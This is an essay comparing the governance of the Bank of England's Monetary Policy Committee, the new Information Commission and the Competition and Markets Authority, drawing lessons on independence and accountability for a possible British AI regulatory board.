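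Section 10 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* removed monetary policy from the Treasury's power to direct the Bank, which dates from 1946. Section 11 requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. The Treasury defines price stability, and since 2003 it has set the target at 2 percent inflation. It must publish the target and restate it at least once a year, so a chancellor who wanted lower interest rates could raise the target but would have to do so publicly.

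Under the act, nine people vote on the rate: the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outside members whom the Chancellor appoints. The Crown appoints the governor and deputies on ministers' advice, and the governor consults the Chancellor before choosing the chief economist, so ministers influence every appointment. The committee's independence comes from the rules that apply after appointment. Outside members serve three-year terms, and the Chancellor can appoint the same person only twice, according to Better Regulation's *Schedule 3 Monetary Policy Committee*. The Bank can remove an outside member only on stated grounds, such as unfitness, and only with the Chancellor's consent, so neither can do so alone.

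A separate group, the court of directors, manages the Bank. The act excludes monetary policy from the court's responsibilities but requires it to review the procedures the committee follows. In the OECD's terms, the Bank has a governing board to run the organisation and a commission to set the interest rate.

The committee meets eight times a year and publishes minutes that show how each member voted. A Treasury representative attends and can discuss policy but has no vote, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Committee*. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why, but the letter carries no penalty. Andrew Bailey wrote a series of these letters as inflation climbed to 11.1 percent in October 2022, and he kept his job.

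The Treasury also kept a reserve power, under section 19 of the act, to direct the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must first consult the governor and must lay the order before Parliament. The order takes effect before Parliament votes but lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days. No chancellor used this power in the act's first 25 years.

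### What an AI body could copy

The Office for National Statistics measures inflation every month, and neither the Chancellor nor the committee can alter the result. Nobody measures AI risk in this way. After a year without a disaster, the public cannot tell whether the regulator was careful or just lucky. A minister could set a target based on a hacking test, but it would not cover dangers that the test missed.

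The Bank also does work that has no numerical target. It must "protect and enhance" financial stability, and it supervises individual banks and insurers as the Prudential Regulation Authority. Parliament later extended the ban on Treasury directions to this supervision, as Better Regulation's *Schedule 2, Part 2 Other Acts* sets out. Supervision is closer to a release decision than setting interest rates is, because supervisors judge one firm at a time on uncertain evidence, though they have capital rules and a long history of failed banks to learn from. The ban does not prove that they supervise well, but it shows that Parliament can stop ministers from directing a body even when its work has no numerical target.

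A minister could give an AI board its aims in a published letter each year. The minister might put cyber-attacks and biological weapons first, and state that no model should give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. The board would have to decide what counts as serious help and how to test for it, so it would have more discretion than the committee has over a 2 percent target. The fixed order of duties is also worth copying. A board told to protect the public and, subject to that, to support growth would know which aim comes first.

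Events, rather than a number, could trigger an AI body's open letters. The body's head might have to write to the minister within a week if a model it had cleared caused serious harm, or if a developer refused it access. In September 2026 the public learned from the press that the White House had asked companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. Under such a rule, the institute's director would have had to announce any loss of access.

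Recording votes by name suits decisions about releasing a model better than test results, because a vote cannot settle whether a model broke into a network. An AI board could also give the intelligence agencies a seat like the Treasury's, which would let them share what they know with members without voting. This would weaken the argument that only a minister can act on secret evidence.

The reserve power may be the most useful part to copy. A minister who feared an attack could overrule the board and order a model offline that day, but would then have to win a vote in Parliament. Howard Lutnick's order against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect just as quickly, but he did not have to publish it or ask Congress to confirm it. A reserve power for AI would need a deadline shorter than 28 days, because Lutnick's controls lasted only 18. Eight meetings a year would also be far too few for an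 AI board, although the Bank's committee can act faster in an emergency. In March 2020 it held special meetings and cut interest rates twice within nine days.

A history of the Bank of England's objectives, published by the Bank, mentions the worry about transferring responsibility to "unelected technocrats". That worry is stronger for AI because the committee mostly uses interest rates to pursue one main aim, while a decision to hold back a model could affect national security, jobs and scientific research at once. If the minister's letter was vague, the board would have to choose between these aims itself. The Bank's arrangement would therefore suit AI only if politicians were willing to state how much risk they accept.

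### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

Moving a decision from one chancellor to nine voters makes sense only if groups decide well. As vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Alan Blinder got the impression that committees were slow to change course, and he later tested it with his Princeton colleague John Morgan. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) reports two experiments, each with 20 groups of five students who played both alone and together.

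In the urn game, a computer drew balls from an urn that began half red and half blue and switched at a random moment to 70 percent one colour. Students had to name that colour and lost a point for each draw they waited after the switch. In the interest-rate game, they tried to keep unemployment and inflation on target in a simulated economy after an unannounced shock.

| Result | Alone | In groups |
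|---|---|---|
| Urn game: average score out of 100 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Urn game: wrong colour | 15.7% | 10.7% |
| Urn game: average delay, in draws | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Interest-rate game: average score out of 100 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest-rate game: first move in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Interest-rate game: average delay, in simulated quarters | 2.45 | 2.30 |

Groups scored about 3.5 percent higher in both games, and the differences in delay were small enough to be due to chance. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made little difference, because members who disagreed usually went along once three or four others agreed.

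The result on speed is only partly reassuring for an AI regulator, because Blinder and Morgan measured how much information people needed before they decided, not how long they took. They were "quite certain" that groups in the urn game took longer by the clock. A board that needed no extra test results but spent three more days in discussion would still delay a release. *Leadership in Groups*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four, and that having a designated leader did not help. An AI board could probably be small without performing much worse.

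Staff at the Bank of England ran their own version of the interest-rate game with 34 committees of five students from the London School of Economics. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, found a much larger gap than at Princeton, with committees averaging 68 and individuals 41. Their scoring punished misses about four times as heavily, which probably explains some of the difference. Inexperience also lowered the individual average, as students averaged 51 when they played alone again in the last four rounds, after practising in committees.

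Each committee followed its median vote, so one or two very bad players could do little damage. Lombardelli and colleagues estimated that this explained only part of the improvement and attributed most of the rest to members learning from one another's votes. Committees that could discuss their decisions scored 67 and silent ones scored 69, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Committees were also much better at avoiding disasters. Some individuals finished rounds with heavily negative scores, but only one committee fell below zero, and only slightly. Avoiding disasters may matter more for AI than the average score does, because one disastrous release could outweigh many good decisions.

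These games leave out much of what makes AI regulation hard. The students shared a goal, saw their scores and played again within minutes. Members of an AI board would disagree about how much danger to accept, might wait years to learn they were wrong, and would hear from companies with billions at stake. The experiments also did not test whether politicians should stay out of decisions. A minister who asked five experts to vote and followed the result might get much of the same benefit.

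### Independence and accountability in 30 countries

Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, with 315 yearly observations. They scored each authority's formal independence on 18 items, such as the length of its leaders' terms, the grounds for dismissing them and whether a politician could overturn its decisions. They scored accountability separately on 11 items, such as whether the authority had to send reports to the government and whether parliament could question its head.

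They measured quality by the trade publication Global Competition Review's star ratings, which run from one to five. The publication surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, then adds its own staff's judgement.

More independent authorities had better ratings, even after Koop and Hanretty allowed for staff numbers, legal powers and the effectiveness of each country's government. In their model, an average authority had a 20 percent chance of earning four stars or more. Raising its independence from the average to the top fifth increased that chance to just over 40 percent. A similar rise in accountability cut the chance to 11.6 percent, though this effect was not significant in every version of the analysis.

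The result on accountability is a poor reason to stop reporting to Parliament. The rules in the study mostly concern routine plans, budgets and reports, and Koop and Hanretty suggest these may take up staff time or lead officials to anticipate what politicians want. They also think democratic legitimacy may be worth these drawbacks. Their accountability score did not cover published votes or open letters after a failure, so the Bank's kind of accountability might have different effects.

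The study excluded competition authorities inside ministries, so it compares more independent regulators with less independent ones rather than boards with ministers. Its independence score measures legal independence, not independence in practice, and leaves out who appoints the leaders. Strong legal protection does not seem to be essential everywhere, since Germany's Federal Cartel Office reached five stars with a low independence score. Jordana and Rosas studied banking regulators in 81 countries and found that the benefits of independence depended largely on a country's politics.

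Competition authorities also work with established economic methods and decades of court rulings. Frontier AI regulators have neither, and they are too new for a similar comparison of their records. The study gives moderate support to keeping politicians out of individual cases, but it cannot show how much this would change decisions about models.

### From one commissioner to a board

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces British data protection law, including against companies that use personal data to train or run AI. Until 30 September 2026, the law gave all of the office's powers to one person, the Information Commissioner. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolished that post and transferred its functions to an Information Commission. The commission's board has seats for a chair, a chief executive and seven non-executive members, according to *Ex-senior civil servant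 among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (Markson, 2026).

In March 2026, Lord Leong told peers on the government's behalf that sharing power across a board would ensure "diversity and resilience" in decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026). The government also told the Commons that the change would bring the regulator into line with others such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, as Parallel Parliament records. The regulator's board members had long wanted the change. Nicola Wood, its senior independent director, wrote in the ICO's *Senior Independent Director's report* that the change would make the regulator more robust and its accountability clearer.

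The argument about resilience grew stronger when John Edwards, the commissioner, stepped aside during an investigation into personnel matters and then resigned on 19 June 2026. Stan (2026), in *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*, reports that Edwards had admitted "inappropriate" humour and that no commissioner had resigned in this way in the office's 40-year history. Staff kept working under delegated powers, according to the ICO, but those powers still legally belonged to a post that nobody held. Edwards had also been due to chair the new board, as the law firm CMS notes. A full board that lost its chair would still have eight members who could make decisions.

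The new board has not yet had its full membership. The government named the seven non-executive members on 15 July and invited applications for chair until 19 August, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026). When the Commission took over on 30 September, the search for a chair was still under way and Paul Arnold was leading the staff as interim chief executive, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*. One of the board's first acts was to make Maggie Carver deputy chair so that she could do the chair's work in the meantime.

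The Commission did keep its powers and duties when a different minister became responsible for it, because they were set out in an act. The science and technology department began the search for a chair, but Andy Burnham broke that department up in July, and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took over the search. The AI Security Institute lost the same parent department that summer. The proposals to give the institute a statute would put its powers and duties in an act too.

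It is too early to know whether the board will make better decisions. National Law Review's *The ICO's New Name and Governance Structure* describes a board that handles strategy and oversight while the chief executive runs daily operations. It would then be more like a governing board than a commission, although the government describes its members as collectively responsible for decisions. If the chief executive settles most cases, the experiments on voting will have little relevance to those cases.

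Ministers still choose the board's members. The ICO's announcement of the change also lists "supporting innovation and economic growth" among the regulator's aims, alongside protecting people's rights. A minister who cared mainly about growth could put pressure on the members without giving them an order.

### The chair who left early

Ministers had already put such pressure on another British regulator. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is a statutory body with a board, and it decides ordinary merger cases without instructions from ministers. On 21 January 2025 the government announced that the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, was leaving, well before his term ended. Ministers wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth and did not think he was the person to lead that change. They made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair, although the CMA could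 investigate Amazon.

Rules on dismissal give a chair little protection against a minister who asks for a resignation. Because Bokkerink formally stepped down, ministers never had to prove misconduct or defend a dismissal in court. By contrast, Donald Trump openly dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission two months later, and the courts had to decide whether that was lawful.

There is no good evidence that the change of chair decided a case. Groups drawn from a separate panel of experts, not the chair, ruled on the most serious mergers. Six weeks after the change, the authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law, but it had reached the same conclusion about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, while Bokkerink was chair. The change more likely affected the people who remained, who had seen what could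 happen to a regulator that ministers considered bad for growth.

An AI board would face similar pressure the first time it held back a model that ministers hoped would help the economy. The Bank's committee is less exposed, because a chancellor who forced out one member would change only one vote in nine. An AI law could go further by requiring a minister who asks a chair to leave early to publish the reasons, and by letting a committee of MPs question both the minister and the chair before a successor takes over.

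### The six questions

The table compares the Bank's decisions on interest rates with the Commission's decisions on data protection, because neither body tests AI models or decides on their release.

| Question | Bank of England | Information Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | Ministers influence all nine appointments. The Bank can remove an outside member only on stated grounds and with the Chancellor's consent. | The Secretary of State appoints the non-executive members, and the ministry recruits the chair. Dismissing the chair requires the agreement of both Houses of Parliament. |
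| Who sets the budget? | The Bank sets its own and recovers the cost of its policy work through a levy on banks. | Organisations that use personal data pay most of the cost through fees, which ministers set. |
| Who can direct the work? | The Treasury sets the inflation target but cannot direct the interest rate, except under its reserve power. | Nobody may instruct it on a case, though ministers can press it to support growth. |
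| Who controls publication? | The Bank must publish minutes that show each member's vote. | The Commission decides which findings and penalties to publish. |
| Who decides? | Nine members, by majority vote. | The members are collectively responsible, but the chief executive runs daily operations. |
| Who can review? | MPs question the members, and the court of directors reviews their procedures. | A tribunal can hear appeals against fines and orders. |
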